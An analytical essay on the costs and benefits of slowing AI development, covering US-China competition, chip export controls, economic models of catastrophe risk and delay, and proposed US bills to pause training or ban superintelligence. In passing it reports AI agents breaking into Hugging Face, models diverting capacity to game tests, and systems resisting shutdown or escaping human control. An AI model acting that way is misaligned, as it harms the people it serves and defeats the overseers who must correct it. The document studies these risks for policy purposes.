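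If the United States slowed down, China would be more likely to gain the lead in AI than the income from it. China's six leading AI companies earn about a tenth as much from AI as OpenAI and Anthropic do, according to Epoch AI. Most of them give away their best models, so American cloud companies could run those models for American customers and keep much of the money. ChinaTalk expects a slowdown to hurt American laboratories but doubts that the lost revenue would necessarily go to Chinese ones. The income would be more likely to move to China if Chinese models became clearly better than anything an American company could sell.

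### Why a release delay is different

A delay in public release slows only the developers who copy, because it does not slow American training. If American companies kept every new model to themselves for an extra six months, Chinese developers would have to learn from models six months older, and would fall from 6.5 months behind the true frontier to about 12.5. American customers would be using older models too, so the gap between the products on sale would stay at 6.5 months.

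In this simple picture, the true American lead cannot exceed 13 months, which is how far Chinese developers would trail if they copied nothing. If the delay lasted longer than that, the best Chinese models on sale would be better than the best American ones. A 60-day wait for safety tests is far shorter, so the race with China is a poor argument against it. But a delay protects the lead only if the unreleased models stay secret. Thieves could steal a model during the delay, and ideas also spread when researchers talk or change jobs.

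### Export controls as a test

Since 2022 the United States has restricted China's access to advanced AI chips. These restrictions are the closest thing to a large real-world trial of a compute limit, although one country imposed them on another.

The controls have raised China's costs without stopping it from competing. The AI Futures Project tentatively estimates that they make compute about 60% more expensive for Chinese companies. It also cites reports that those companies spent about a quarter as much on AI chips in 2025 as American companies did. Together, these figures would mean that American companies added about 6.4 times as much compute, with the higher price accounting for only about a quarter of the gap on a logarithmic scale. At about three months per doubling, the price difference adds about two months to the American lead. The controls may have a larger effect than this, because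 some Chinese companies cannot get the chips they want at any price.

Heim explains in *Chinese AI Will Match America's* (2025) why China keeps producing good models. A country with fewer chips can still concentrate them on one flagship training run. That leaves fewer for experiments and for serving customers, so the shortage harms the country's AI industry as a whole more than its best model.

Smuggling has also weakened the test. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100 equivalents were smuggled into China through 2025, with a median estimate of 660,000, about a third of all China's compute. Programmable Mutter pointed out in January 2025 that officials can follow international payments through central clearing systems but have no comparable way to track physical goods.

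In November 2026, after a scandal over Nvidia's chief executive and a suspected Chinese agent, the Commerce Department moved to stop Chinese developers from renting restricted chips in overseas data centres. The Institute for Progress estimates that rented chips supply nearly a quarter of China's AI compute and smuggled chips another fifth, according to Mint's *America’s new chip controls will hit China’s AI industry hard*. If China lost both, and the 16-fold figure includes both, the American advantage would rise to about 29 times. That would add nearly three months to the American lead, assuming no copying.

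Chinese companies already report difficulties. Tencent's president said its model training would slow and updates would come later. Lin's *US Curbs On Overseas Computing Could Delay Flagship Chinese SI Models* cites a person familiar with Moonshot, who said the company's major releases, now about six months apart, could be more than a year apart if it lost all its overseas compute. Zhipu's GLM-5.5 was due in November and is late, but the new rule can hardly be the only reason, because it had been in force for just a week when Reuters reported the delay. Tom's Hardware's *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* reports an estimate that the gap, now three to six months, could widen to nine, but that estimate combines the effects of the chip rules and the new defences against copying.

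It is harder to say what the controls have cost American suppliers. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) cites licensing records showing that the Commerce Department had approved the sale of nearly 880,000 Nvidia and AMD chips to Chinese buyers by May 2026. None had shipped by then. At $31,000 to $40,000 each, roughly the price of an H100, they would have brought in $27 billion to $35 billion. But that figure doesn't measure the cost of the controls, because Washington had allowed these sales and China in effect blocked imports of Nvidia's H200 to encourage companies to buy Chinese chips. The $1 trillion fall in Nvidia's market value in November doesn't measure it either, since it followed the chief executive's resignation.

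A limit the United States placed on itself would cost those suppliers much more. According to Epoch AI, 72% of the AI compute added since 2022 has gone to the United States and about 10% to China, including chips that China made itself. While chips are scarce, a supplier that loses a Chinese order can usually sell to an American data centre instead. If American data centres stopped buying, it would have no comparable market.

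China's modest slowdown may understate how much a self-imposed limit would slow the country that adopted it. Chinese developers could copy from a leader that was still advancing, but American developers under a limit would have no leader to copy. Chinese companies have also had strong reasons to evade a foreign government's rules, and their own government has had little reason to stop them. A government that limited its own industry could send inspectors into the data centres, so fewer chips would probably escape the limit.

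Restrictions also change what the other side does. Brookings' *Are the US and China really in an AI "race"?* (2026) notes that Chinese policymakers have good reason to build a fully self-reliant chip industry. If they succeed, the United States will lose leverage it might need to negotiate a joint limit.

### Who stops first?

A joint limit would remove the main objection to a unilateral one. If both governments thought that more capable AI might escape human control, each would be better off if both stopped than if both raced. But each would be worst off if it stopped while the other continued in secret, so before stopping, each would want proof that the other was stopping too. To provide that proof, each would have to let foreign inspectors or monitoring devices into some of its most sensitive buildings.

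The Institute for Progress suggests working out how to verify a halt in AI development before anyone has to stop. It wants the United States to use its new AI dialogue with China, announced by the two governments in September 2026, to write guidelines on rapid gains in capability and prepare verification measures. It also proposes building a fully verifiable data centre and giving intelligence agencies ways to monitor compute without the other side's help. These steps would be useful even if no agreement followed, and they would not reduce the US lead.

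The order matters because the lead is short. If the United States stopped training now and waited the one or two years that Plan A allows for verification technology, it could lose its whole 13-month lead before it could check on China. A partial limit would be a safer opening offer. Giving up half their compute would shorten American laboratories' present lead by less than two months, and they could take the chips back if China did not respond.

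American politicians may reject even that. When Qian asked people in Washington how large a lead would be enough, nobody had a clear answer, and she concludes that "get ahead first" could become a permanent argument against slowing down. The institute recommends widening the lead through tighter chip controls while also talking to Beijing. The controls would give the United States more time to negotiate, but also give China another reason to think that a joint limit was meant to keep it in second place.

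## When is a slowdown worth its cost?

A slowdown means less consumption and, if better AI would have improved medicine, more deaths, but it may lower the chance of a catastrophe. To compare these effects, economists put a price on risk. US government agencies value a life at around $10 million when they decide whether a safety rule is worth its cost. Such figures are based on how people already trade money against small dangers. If workers accept $1,000 less pay to avoid a 1 in 10,000 chance of dying, they value a life at $10 million.

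On this basis, a delay is worth its cost if

fall in the risk of catastrophe × $10 million > lost output per person + extra risk of ordinary death × $10 million

A catastrophe here means that AI kills everyone. The extra risk of ordinary death is the chance that, during the delay, a person dies of something faster progress would have cured.

The reduction in catastrophe risk needed to justify a delay varies widely across the earlier growth estimates. If new models would add 3.8 percentage points to yearly growth, a two-year delay lowers output by 7%, or about $6,000 a year for each American. Over 20 years that comes to $120,000, so the delay would have to lower the risk of catastrophe by 1.2 percentage points to justify the loss. If new models would add only Acemoglu's 0.07 points, the loss is about $120 a year, and lowering the risk by 0.024 points would be enough.

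Deaths during a delay can matter as much as lost output. About 170,000 people die every day (Bostrom (2026), *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*), or about 0.76% of the world's population each year. A two-year delay adds 0.15 percentage points to the threshold if faster AI would have prevented one in ten of these deaths, and 1.5 points if it would have prevented all of them.

### Why wealth may make people more cautious

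Stanford economist Charles Jones argued in 2016 that life becomes more valuable as people grow richer, because each extra dollar benefits them less while an extra year of life remains worth having. A rich society may therefore do best to slow or even stop a dangerous technology.

In 2024 Jones applied the idea to AI, asking how much risk people should accept if AI would raise growth to 10% a year but might kill everyone. Bostrom notes in a summary of this work that the answer depends heavily on how fast the benefit of extra consumption shrinks as people get richer. People should accept much more risk if AI would also help them live longer.

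A simplified version of the problem shows why. Economists often describe the well-being from a year of consumption c as

u(c) = ū + c^(1−θ) ÷ (1−θ)

where ū reflects the value of being alive and θ sets how fast the benefit of consumption shrinks. When θ is 2, each doubling of consumption brings half the gain of the one before. When θ is 1, a logarithm replaces the second term, and every doubling brings the same gain. Jones (2025), in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.’s Existential Risk?*, values the remaining 40 years of a typical American's life at 180 years of consumption, so a year of life is worth 4.5 years of consumption. The table uses that figure to find the largest one-time risk of death worth accepting for various benefits.

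| What AI would bring | θ = 1 | θ = 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Twice the consumption | 13% | 10% |
| Ten times the consumption | 34% | 17% |
| A hundred times the consumption | 51% | 18% |
| The same consumption, twice the years of life | 50% | 50% |

When θ is 2, no amount of wealth could justify a risk above about 18%, but longer lives could. A forecast of medical breakthroughs is therefore a stronger argument against a slowdown than a forecast of very fast growth. But the table compares having AI now with never having it. A temporary limit gives up only a few years of AI's benefits, so a much smaller reduction in risk could justify it.

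### What is one percentage point of risk worth?

In his 2025 paper, Jones assumes that society will build advanced AI and asks how much to spend on making it safer. In his simplest case, if a life is worth $10 million, removing a 1% risk of death is worth 1% × $10 million = $100,000 a person. US output per head is about $85,000, so people should be willing to give up more than a year of output. Spread over 20 years, that would be more than 5% of output each year.

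This case assumes that the spending removes the entire risk. If it lowered the risk by a tenth of a percentage point, it would be worth only $10,000 a person. Jones acknowledges this and multiplies the willingness to pay by a measure of how effective the spending is.

One percentage point is worth about $34 trillion for the roughly 340 million people in the United States. The compute cap in the earlier illustration cost $600 billion per point, so it would be well worth its cost, but that figure rests on an assumed one-point fall.

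Jones counts only people already alive. Shulman and Thornley, in *Longtermism's Limited Role*, also conclude that ordinary cost-benefit analysis justifies much more spending to reduce catastrophic risks. They think a democratic government should rely on that analysis, because a policy based on the interests of all future generations would require extreme sacrifices from people alive today.

Jones modeled how much to spend on lowering the risk, assuming that spending has diminishing returns. In his central case, there is a 1% risk that arrives after ten years. Spending can remove at most half of that risk, and spending a full year's output would remove a quarter of it. The best level of spending is then 15.8% of output every year for the decade. When Jones drew the inputs at random from wide ranges, the best level averaged 8.1%, though it was zero in a third of the draws.

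The March 2025 draft's central result, spending 15.8% of output for ten years, does not fit the simple case. That spending costs about $134,000 a person and lowers the risk from 1% to 0.67%, a reduction worth about $33,000 a person at $10 million a life. The draft appears to measure the value of life in years of consumption but spending in ten-year blocks, which would make the benefit look ten times too large. With both in the same units, the central case would justify no spending. Spending 8.3% of output, the share the draft recommends for a risk of 0.5%, would be justified only if the risk were 5%.

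The simple case avoids this problem because it divides the $100,000 by the number of years. It still gives a sound estimate of what removing a risk is worth, but it doesn't show whether any policy would remove that risk.

### Harms that nobody can undo

In 2024, Daron Acemoglu and Todd Lensman studied technologies with large benefits and large possible harms. They found that delaying adoption can be best if the harms are irreversible, because the delay gives society time to learn how dangerous the technology is.

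Suppose a technology would add $1 trillion a year but has a 5% chance of causing $100 trillion of permanent damage. If a year of study would reveal the danger, waiting costs $1 trillion and avoids an expected loss of $5 trillion. Now suppose society could withdraw the technology at the first sign of trouble, after $2 trillion of damage. The expected loss falls to $0.1 trillion, which is less than the cost of waiting.

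Delaying AI to learn about its dangers makes sense only if people learn something by waiting. Joshua Gans argued in 2025 that there is a case for adopting a technology faster if society learns about it mainly by using it. Under a compute limit, researchers could keep studying the models people already use, but would learn little about the stronger models the limit prevented. The limit would help most if today's models already show milder forms of the dangers stronger ones would pose.

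### Counting the deaths during a delay

Bostrom compares the development of superintelligence to risky surgery on a patient who will otherwise die. He considers only people alive today, and assumes they have 40 years left on average. If superintelligence cured ageing and kept everyone's risk of death at that of a healthy 20-year-old, they could expect to live about 1,400 years. Launching it would raise life expectancy as long as

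(1 − risk of catastrophe) × 1,400 > 40

which holds for any risk below 97%. The assumption about medicine does most of the work. If superintelligence added only 20 years, the cut-off would fall to 33%.

Few people would take a gamble just because it raised their life expectancy. Most would refuse a coin toss that either doubled their remaining years or killed them at once. Bostrom therefore also counts each extra year for less than the one before. With the value he takes from health economics, the cut-off falls only to about 93%.

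The more relevant question for a slowdown is how long to wait. Bostrom assumes that safety research cuts the risk by a fixed percentage each year, while people keep dying of ordinary causes. The best delay is then

t = (1 ÷ r) × ln[p × (m₀ + r) ÷ (m₀ − m₁)]

where p is the risk of catastrophe if launch happens today and r is the rate at which research lowers it. m₀ is the yearly death rate before superintelligence (1 in 40) and m₁ the rate afterwards (1 in 1,400). If the formula gives a negative number, it is best to launch immediately. The table shows some results.

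| Risk if launched today | Risk falls 10% a year | Risk falls 50% a year | Risk falls 90% a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | No delay | 7 months | 8 months |
| 20% | 8 months | 2.6 years | 1.3 years |
| 50% | 9.4 years | 3.9 years | 1.7 years |
| 80% | 13.8 years | 4.6 years | 1.9 years |

Long delays make sense only when the risk is high and safety research makes slow but real progress, because a short wait is enough if progress is fast, and waiting achieves little if there is hardly any.

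These delays are probably too short even on Bostrom's own terms. His model's annual death rate of 2.5% (1 in 40) gives the right life expectancy but is more than three times the actual rate of 0.76%. Most people alive today will die decades from now, so fewer people would die during a delay of a few years than the model predicts. With the actual rate, the best delay for a 20% risk that falls by 10% a year grows from eight months to about 11 years.

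The length of the delay also depends on the discount rate, which reduces the weight of later benefits. At 3% a year, the eight-month delay lengthens to 2.6 years, because centuries of extra life count for much less. But if life after superintelligence would also be far better than life today, a higher discount rate can favour an earlier launch, since impatient people want the improvement sooner.

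Bostrom's more detailed models suggest that researchers will learn fastest once they can study a finished system. He recommends moving quickly until such a system exists, then pausing for months or a few years before full deployment. A compute cap instead delays the system itself, and might leave no political support for a pause once it exists. But Bostrom's plan requires developers to hold a dangerous system securely without using it, and Barnett considers the release of such a model almost impossible to reverse.

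The best launch date also differs between people. Those who are old, ill or poor have less to lose and less time to wait, so Bostrom thinks they should generally prefer an earlier launch. A healthy 20-year-old can wait much longer. If a government gives extra weight to the worst off, in line with many theories of justice, the best delay becomes shorter. It becomes longer if years of life after about 70 have little value, a view Bostrom rejects.

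His largest omission is future generations, who would never exist if AI killed everyone. An earlier model, from Binder (2021), *A simple model of AGI deployment risk*, can better account for them because it compares the risk from AI with other threats to humanity's survival. In that model, the best time to launch is when another year of safety work would raise the chance of survival by only as much as the other threats would lower it. Suppose those threats carry a 0.1% risk each year and safety research cuts the risk from AI by 10% a year. Waiting is then worthwhile until the risk from AI has fallen to about 1%. If the 0.1% is replaced with 0.76%, the share of people who die each year from all causes, that threshold rises to about 7%. Binder was surprised at how easily a risk of a few percent could be a rational gamble for humanity.

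Haggstrom, in *Full speed ahead*, reads Bostrom's paper *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* as an argument for accelerating AI, a position he finds abhorrent in present circumstances. A commenter on LessWrong expected people to quote the paper's slogans as if they supported acceleration. Someone who appears to be Bostrom replied that he would not endorse the paper's narrow perspective as the correct one overall, but thought it could be part of a more plausible view. When he introduced the paper on the forum, Bostrom advised readers not to fixate on the numbers.

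### How a pause could backfire

All these calculations assume that a government can choose a delay as if it were setting a dial. Bostrom lists 14 ways in which a pause, or a campaign for one, could make things worse. Two of them are compute overhang and a control apparatus that pushes society towards totalitarianism. Others would change the terms of the trade-off itself:

- The pause comes too early. People decide it was pointless and refuse to pause again when it would help.
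- An exemption for national security moves AI work from companies to the military, where there is less public oversight and perhaps less skill at alignment.
- The pause causes a recession. People come to see the world as a fight over limited resources, and conflict increases.
- Society stays exposed for longer to the dangers of existing AI, which better AI could have reduced.
- A short pause becomes permanent because each group of leaders finds a reason to extend it.

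He does not estimate how likely any of these risks is, but he compares different kinds of pause. He considers a pause least dangerous when a leading company uses part of its lead to take extra care, because the pause ends when a rival catches up. A government moratorium can last longer but brings more of the risks on his list. A strict global ban could prevent some of them, such as a shift to military projects, but is the most likely to become permanent because no country could continue the work.

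This ranking makes it hard to decide how long strict compute limits should last. Promising a fixed end date would reduce the danger of a permanent ban, but it would also reduce the benefit if safety research turned out to need longer. The proposed treaty without an end date carries more risk of a permanent ban than the proposals for a pause of about ten years, but it allows more time for safety research.

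### Does the market build too much AI capacity?

A government that doesn't fear extinction might still want to limit compute if companies invest more in AI than is good for everyone else. *AI Misalignment and the Limits of Market Discipline* (Pinter, 2026) examines when this happens. Pinter is an economist at the Bank for International Settlements, which serves central banks.

In his model, companies hand computing capacity to AI agents. Each agent divides its capacity between useful work and an unauthorised task that earns it a score, such as passing a test without solving the real problem. The more capacity agents divert in total, the likelier a loss that destroys part of the whole economy's output. An agent chooses the amount b to divert so as to maximise

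m × profit(A − b) + score(b)

where A is the company's AI capacity and m is the share of profits that owners expect to keep after the possible loss. If there is a 10% chance of losing half of all output, m is 0.95.

Price changes partly limit diversion. When agents do less useful work, companies need fewer workers to complement it, so wages fall. Lower wages make an additional hour of useful AI work more profitable, which gives agents more reason to do it. But a greater risk of loss lowers m without lowering the score, which encourages diversion. The economy can therefore settle at either a low or a high level of diversion.

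In a one-sector economy, companies can build too much capacity because each ignores its effect on the others. When they all expand, wages rise, which makes useful AI work less profitable. The additional diversion also makes a loss more likely for everyone. Under certain conditions, a small coordinated cut in capacity would leave people better off.

The result can reverse with two sectors. In Pinter's example, the sectors make software and devices, and consumers want both together. If device makers install more AI capacity, they produce more devices, and software becomes relatively scarce. Its price rises, so the software agents switch to useful work. Total diversion can fall even though it increases among device makers. In that case the market has built too little capacity in one of the sectors, and a limit on that sector would make people worse off. The result doesn't reverse if consumers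 can easily use one product in place of the other.

The model gives more support to limits on particular uses than to a uniform cap on compute. In the model, a cheaper alternative is a small coordinated shift of spending from AI capacity to checking what agents do, which can reduce diversion without reducing useful output. If companies check more but keep the same capacity, rising wages partly cancel the benefit.

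Nobody has observed most of the quantities in the model, so Pinter asked frontier language models for plausible values. Their central answers imply little diversion and only a small effect from the shared risk, but their adverse scenarios imply much larger losses. He calls the exercise exploratory, and it does not replace data on how agents behave in real companies.

### Why the date of a pause matters

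*Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (Gan 2026) assumes, as Gan's model of agreements does, that AI takes 18 months to go from automating coding to surpassing human experts. It puts the chance of catastrophe at 75% if nothing slows this progress. Both figures are judgements by the AI Futures Project.

At any moment, the danger is

(danger of running the current model + danger of each advance × speed of progress) × e^(−S)

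where S is the stock of safety knowledge. A pause removes the danger from new advances while it lasts, but people remain exposed to the current model.

Gan's most surprising result is that a 12-month pause at the start lowers the chance of catastrophe from 75% to about 70% even if safety research achieves nothing, so that S stays at zero. Gan adds up the danger over the whole period into a cumulative total H, and the chance of catastrophe is 1 − e^(−H). The pause itself adds only 0.028 to H, because the first model is not very dangerous. Compute quadruples during the pause, so the developer then passes through the most dangerous levels faster, which reduces H by 0.201. Overall, H falls from 1.386 to 1.213.

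The later a one-year pause begins, the more dangerous the model that stays in place during it. The added risk from exposure to that model equals the risk the pause avoids if the pause begins in month 12.8. A pause that begins later than that increases the overall risk.

This benefit comes entirely from the growth in compute during the pause. If a limit also froze the stock of chips, the developer could not speed up afterwards, and a pause without useful research would only add danger. The benefit also depends on progress at twice the speed being only twice as dangerous at any moment. If the danger rises faster than that, the catch-up could do more harm than good, which is the usual worry about compute overhang.

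The case for a pause is much stronger if safety research works. In Gan's main scenario, each month of safety research removes 8.3% of all later danger. A developer that pauses for the first 12 months and moves its research compute into safety would lower the chance of catastrophe from 75% to 15%, as long as it then follows its original path without speeding up. Without growth in compute, even a short pause is no longer worthwhile if it begins after month 16.7. If all the compute goes to customers instead of safety research, the cutoff is month 14.8.

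However, Gan chose the 8.3%, rather than measuring it, so that the model would reproduce another judgement by the AI Futures Project, that a strict safety regime would cut the risk from 75% to about 40%. The model's results therefore depend on the assumption that research is that productive, and are not evidence for it.

Slower progress carries a similar danger. One of Gan's rules limits research to 7.7% of compute and extends the 18 months to 30. If safety research achieves nothing, the rule raises the chance of catastrophe by 5.4 percentage points, because people spend longer with each dangerous model. Another rule, which requires developers to do research with the model they had 21 months earlier, raises the chance by 16.8 points. It resembles Amodei's proposed waiting period, but his would last only 60 to 90 days.

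Gan also asks whether a government could promise both a ceiling on monthly danger and a delay of no more than a year. In his scenario, the final model would be 57 times too dangerous without safety knowledge. Even with all compute devoted to safety, researchers would need 17.2 of the 30 available months to close that gap. If research is less than 57% as productive as he assumes, no policy can meet both limits. If it is at least 69% as productive, a year of pure safety research followed by normal development would meet them. Under that plan, customers would lose about 13% of the value of AI services over five years, including all of the value in the first two years.

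### The inputs that decide the answer

These models disagree mainly because their inputs differ, most of all the probability of catastrophe without a slowdown. Estimates of that probability are opinions, since no such catastrophe has ever happened. A survey of more than 2,500 AI researchers produced median estimates of 5% or 10%, depending on the question. The forecasting group Samotsvety put the chance of a takeover by misaligned AI at 25% by 2100, and the AI Futures Project uses 75% for its 18-month period. If a life is valued at $10 million, removing a tenth of the risk is worth $50,000 a person when the risk is 5% and $750,000 when it is 75%.

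Whose lives to count is a moral choice that evidence cannot settle. In Jones's model, also counting one future generation the size of today's population triples the value of preventing a catastrophe. The discount rate is partly a moral choice too. At Jones's 1% rate, a benefit 30 years away keeps about three-quarters of its value, but at the RAND study's 8% rate it keeps only a tenth.

No experiment has shown whether people would use the extra time well. Researchers could test part of this now, for example by giving several teams different amounts of time and compute to remove a known fault from a model, then comparing how often the fault returned. Repeating the test on a stronger model would show how much of what the teams learned still applied. But the results would cover only faults that people already know how to detect, and the catastrophe in these models could come from a fault they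 don't know how to detect.

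## Would the public support it or turn against it?

Voters could force a government to abandon a slowdown even if it thinks the slowdown is worth its cost. In the United States, public hostility to AI has so far helped the people who want limits. Many voters dislike data centres, fear for their jobs or worry about where the technology is heading, and several candidates who promised restrictions won in November 2026. But no American has lived under a strict compute limit, so nobody has had a reason to turn against one. Support could fall once people lose money or work because of a limit.

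### The November 2026 vote

AI data centres were a major factor for more than half of voters in the midterm elections, according to CBS News' *Data centers were not winners in the 2026 elections* (2026). Large majorities opposed having one built in their community, nationally and in every Senate battleground. Most of these opponents voted for Democrats, but most Republicans did not want one nearby either. Crowell & Moring cite an exit poll in which 56% of voters called AI and data centres a "crucial or major factor" in their vote for Congress. Voters also passed more than 40 ballot measures to restrict data centres.

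These results don't mean that AI decided the election, since a voter can call several issues major factors. *How key demographic groups voted in the 2026 midterms* (Boston 25 News, 2026) reports that most of the roughly 80,000 people surveyed in the AP Voter Poll named the economy or the state of democracy as the country's top issue. A CBS News analysis (2026) describes the vote as a referendum on President Trump.

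Attitudes to AI itself were negative too. Most voters told CBS that AI does more harm than good. These voters opposed local data centres, while people who expected AI to help society were more open to having them nearby. Rodriguez (2026), a podcast host at 80,000 Hours, says that two thirds of Americans think AI is moving too fast.

That opinion is compatible with almost any policy, from better safety tests to a complete halt. Rodriguez adds that many people who hear "slow down AI" imagine someone switching off ChatGPT. Most proposed limits would leave existing models running, and some people might be more likely to support a limit if they knew that. Others may want slower progress but object to a cap that eliminates jobs.

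### Power bills and the fear of superintelligence

A homeowner who hates a data centre's noise and a researcher who fears human extinction may sign the same petition, but different laws would satisfy them. CBS polling earlier in 2026 found that people were sceptical of local data centres mainly because they expected harm to the environment and local resources. More people thought a data centre would help local tax revenue than thought it would hurt it.

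| Objection | Rule that would answer it | Likely effect on frontier training |
|---|---|---|
| Higher power bills | Data centres pay their full energy and grid costs | Very small |
| Noise, water use and loss of land | Planning rules or a local vote | Small if companies can build elsewhere |
| Lost jobs | Retraining, income support or limits on particular uses | Small |
| Loss of human control, AI-designed weapons | Limits on training or a ban on dangerous capabilities | Large |

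Making data centres pay for their power would barely slow AI. A one-gigawatt site running all year uses about 8.8 billion kilowatt-hours, so each extra cent per kilowatt-hour costs its owner about $88 million a year. Such a site could hold up to 800,000 H100s, worth about $32 billion at $40,000 each. Even a five-cent increase would cost only about 1.4% of the chips' price each year, so the owner would probably still build the site.

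A limit on training may also disappoint people who worry about their jobs, because it would not protect workers whose jobs existing models can already do. If companies moved chips from training to inference, AI services would become cheaper, and employers might replace some workers sooner.

On 9 November, six days after the election, the Senate voted 73 to 25 to advance the Bipartisan American Affordability and Jobs Act. Crowell & Moring report that the bill would change federal permitting and direct the federal energy regulator to protect households from the cost of supplying power to data centres. If it becomes law, voters who only wanted lower electricity bills might be satisfied and stop supporting a compute limit.

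States and towns can do more, because they can refuse a site. Lau and colleagues suggest that states may move faster than Congress, since Democrats gained six governorships and now have 30. Keisha Lance Bottoms, the incoming governor of Georgia, supports a pause in data-centre construction, and so does Gina Hinojosa in Texas. *Democrats' AI Spending Curtailment* (Heffernan, 2026) cites a Goldman Sachs estimate that Democratic-led states backing moratoriums will hold 45% of planned US capacity from January.

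The national effect would depend on how much construction moved to other states. If those states blocked all their planned construction and half of it moved elsewhere, the country would lose about 22% of its planned capacity. Companies would also need to find enough power in the other states, which could delay the sites that moved.

### A freeze on building

The *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act* (2026), which Senator Bernie Sanders introduced in the U.S. Senate in March, would stop companies from building or upgrading AI data centres nationwide. Construction could not "commence or proceed", so the freeze would include projects already under way. Capacity would stop growing almost at once, instead of rising for another two years as unfinished sites opened. The bill does not define upgrading, so an owner who wanted to replace old chips with faster ones might need a court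 to decide whether that was legal.

The bill covers any site used to develop or run AI models "at scale", another phrase it leaves undefined. It also covers sites of more than 20 megawatts that either use liquid cooling or can deliver at least 20 kilowatts to a single server rack. The 20-megawatt rule could cover a large weather-forecasting supercomputer that runs no AI.

A 20-megawatt site is enough for serious training. It could power at most 16,000 H100s, which at 40% utilisation would complete a run of 10^25 FLOP in about 18 days. Regulators' interpretation of "at scale" would determine whether the law stopped a company from building a site just below 20 megawatts for such training.

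The freeze has no end date. To lift it, Congress would have to pass laws that:

- require federal approval of AI products before their release;
- prevent AI from displacing workers and share the industry's wealth with the public;
- ensure that new data centres do not raise electricity bills, harm the environment or receive subsidies;
- give affected communities the power to reject a site;
- ensure that new sites create union jobs.

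One of these laws would also have to explicitly end the moratorium. Some of the conditions are so broad that people could argue for years over whether a law met them. A later Congress could repeal the moratorium without meeting the conditions, but it would need the president's signature or enough votes to override a veto.

*Sanders, Ocasio-Cortez Announce AI Data Center Moratorium Act*, from Sen. Bernie Sanders' office, presents the bill as a pause "to ensure the safety of humanity", but much of the text is about local and economic complaints. The Energy Secretary would have to publish each site's water use, noise levels, emissions and wages every quarter. The required list does not include the number of chips or what their owners train on them, so the reports might not show officials whether a data centre was training a dangerous model.

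The Secretary could issue subpoenas, inspect sites and make future permits depend on compliance. The bill sets no fine or prison term. It would also ban exports of computing hardware for large-scale AI to any country without comparable laws. Few countries, if any, have such laws, so American chip companies would lose most of their foreign market along with new orders at home. But the export ban would make it harder for AI companies to escape the freeze by building abroad.

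### A pause at 10^25 FLOP

On 23 September, Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which would limit AI models instead of buildings. *Sanders superintelligence ban would pause AI and jail violators* (Stan, 2026) reports that the bill would immediately pause work on systems trained with 10^25 or more operations. An American company could still train a model with as much compute as DeepSeek-R1 used, but not with as much as Grok 4 used.

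The pause would last until a new Department of Artificial Intelligence was fully staffed and had set clear rules. Companies would then need a charter from the department to build or sell advanced AI. The length of the pause would therefore depend on politics as much as on safety. A president who disliked the pause could shorten it by hiring quickly and writing lenient rules, while a Senate that refused to confirm the department's leaders might prolong it for years.

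Another part of the bill would permanently ban superintelligence. *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, Sanders and Casar's first summary of the bill, applied the ban to systems that "match or exceed" human performance across a broad range of tasks. By the time they introduced the bill, a system had to exceed human performance across most domains to count as superintelligence, according to Orlando Advocate's *Sanders, Casar Introduce Legislation to Create New Federal Agency*, a copy of their press release. The change matters because some people would say that models already on sale match humans at a broad range of tasks. The ban also covers any system able to plan and carry out the destruction or disempowerment of humanity.

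Crowell & Moring describe more specific criteria, such as the ability to speed up AI research, to enter secure computers without permission, or to keep running when a person tries to shut the system down. OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, so if one such ability were enough, the bill could affect models that people already use. Tom's Guide's *A new bill could ban powerful AI in the US* (2026) says the bill would not automatically prohibit every existing chatbot, but that the department could order a dangerous system to be modified, disconnected from the internet or disabled.

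The penalties are much harsher than those in the data-centre bill. Company decision-makers and people outside the companies could face up to 20 years in prison for reckless violations. Companies could forfeit assets and intellectual property, and could face a "corporate death penalty", which MeriTalk's *Sen. Sanders Introduces Bill to Ban Superintelligent AI* (2026) describes as a permanent forced dissolution. Sanders and Casar compare the prison terms to existing penalties for unlawfully developing nuclear weapons.

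The bill was still in committee in November. Unless Congress passes them first, it and the data-centre bill will lapse when the new Congress meets in January, and their sponsors would have to reintroduce them.

### Supporters, opponents and the votes they need

Senator Bernie Sanders argues that a handful of chief executives should not write their own rules. His staff also point out that Meta, OpenAI and Anthropic each promised to stop or pause if their technology outran their safeguards, and say that none has taken meaningful steps to keep that promise. That is a little unfair to OpenAI and Anthropic, which both interrupted some of their training in August 2026, though only for weeks.

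Several current employees of AI companies endorsed the superintelligence bill, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (2026). Juan Felipe Cerón Uribe, who does safety research at OpenAI, thinks superintelligence could turn out either very well or very badly, and that nobody should take the gamble. Google DeepMind engineer Swante Scholz thinks the present course will most likely end in an existential catastrophe. Their support is more credible because the bill would restrict their own industry, but a few endorsements don't show what most of their colleagues think.

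President Trump, by contrast, told the UN General Assembly in September that AI would be bigger than the Industrial Revolution and that his government would encourage superintelligence, not "rein it in", according to Common Dreams' *Sanders, Casar Unveil Bill to Ban AI Superintelligence*. Heffernan, who writes for investors, calls AI the century's most important technology race and thinks slowing it would be foolish. He expects AI computing to go wherever power is cheap and policy is friendly. If he is right, states with a moratorium would lose investment and slow AI less than supporters hope.

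The industry has funded both sides of the wider debate over AI regulation. Leading the Future, a political fund that backs candidates friendly to AI development, started in August 2025 with more than $100 million in commitments. Its backers include the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. Anthropic gave $20 million in February 2026 to Public First Action, which supports AI safeguards. These sums don't measure how much the industry would spend to fight a compute cap, which would threaten its revenue far more than reporting rules do.

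Democrats will control the new Congress by at least 259 seats to 173 in the House and 56 to 44 in the Senate. Representative Yassamin Ansari wants a pause on advanced AI and a ban on superintelligence to top the agenda on the first day. But overriding a presidential veto takes 290 votes in the House and 67 in the Senate, so even if every Democrat voted for a pause, its supporters would need about 31 Republican representatives and 11 Republican senators.

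Many Democrats would probably not vote for a federal pause. The House version of the data-centre bill, which Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez introduced in June, had 20 co-sponsors in early November, about a tenth of House Democrats. A pause therefore looks unlikely before Trump's term ends in January 2029, unless he changes his mind or many Republicans switch their votes after a serious incident.

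### Would people accept the cost?

Pollsters do not appear to have asked Americans how much they would give up for slower AI. The exit polls don't mention any sacrifice, and neither does the finding that two thirds of Americans think AI is moving too fast. People can agree that it is moving too fast without giving anything up.

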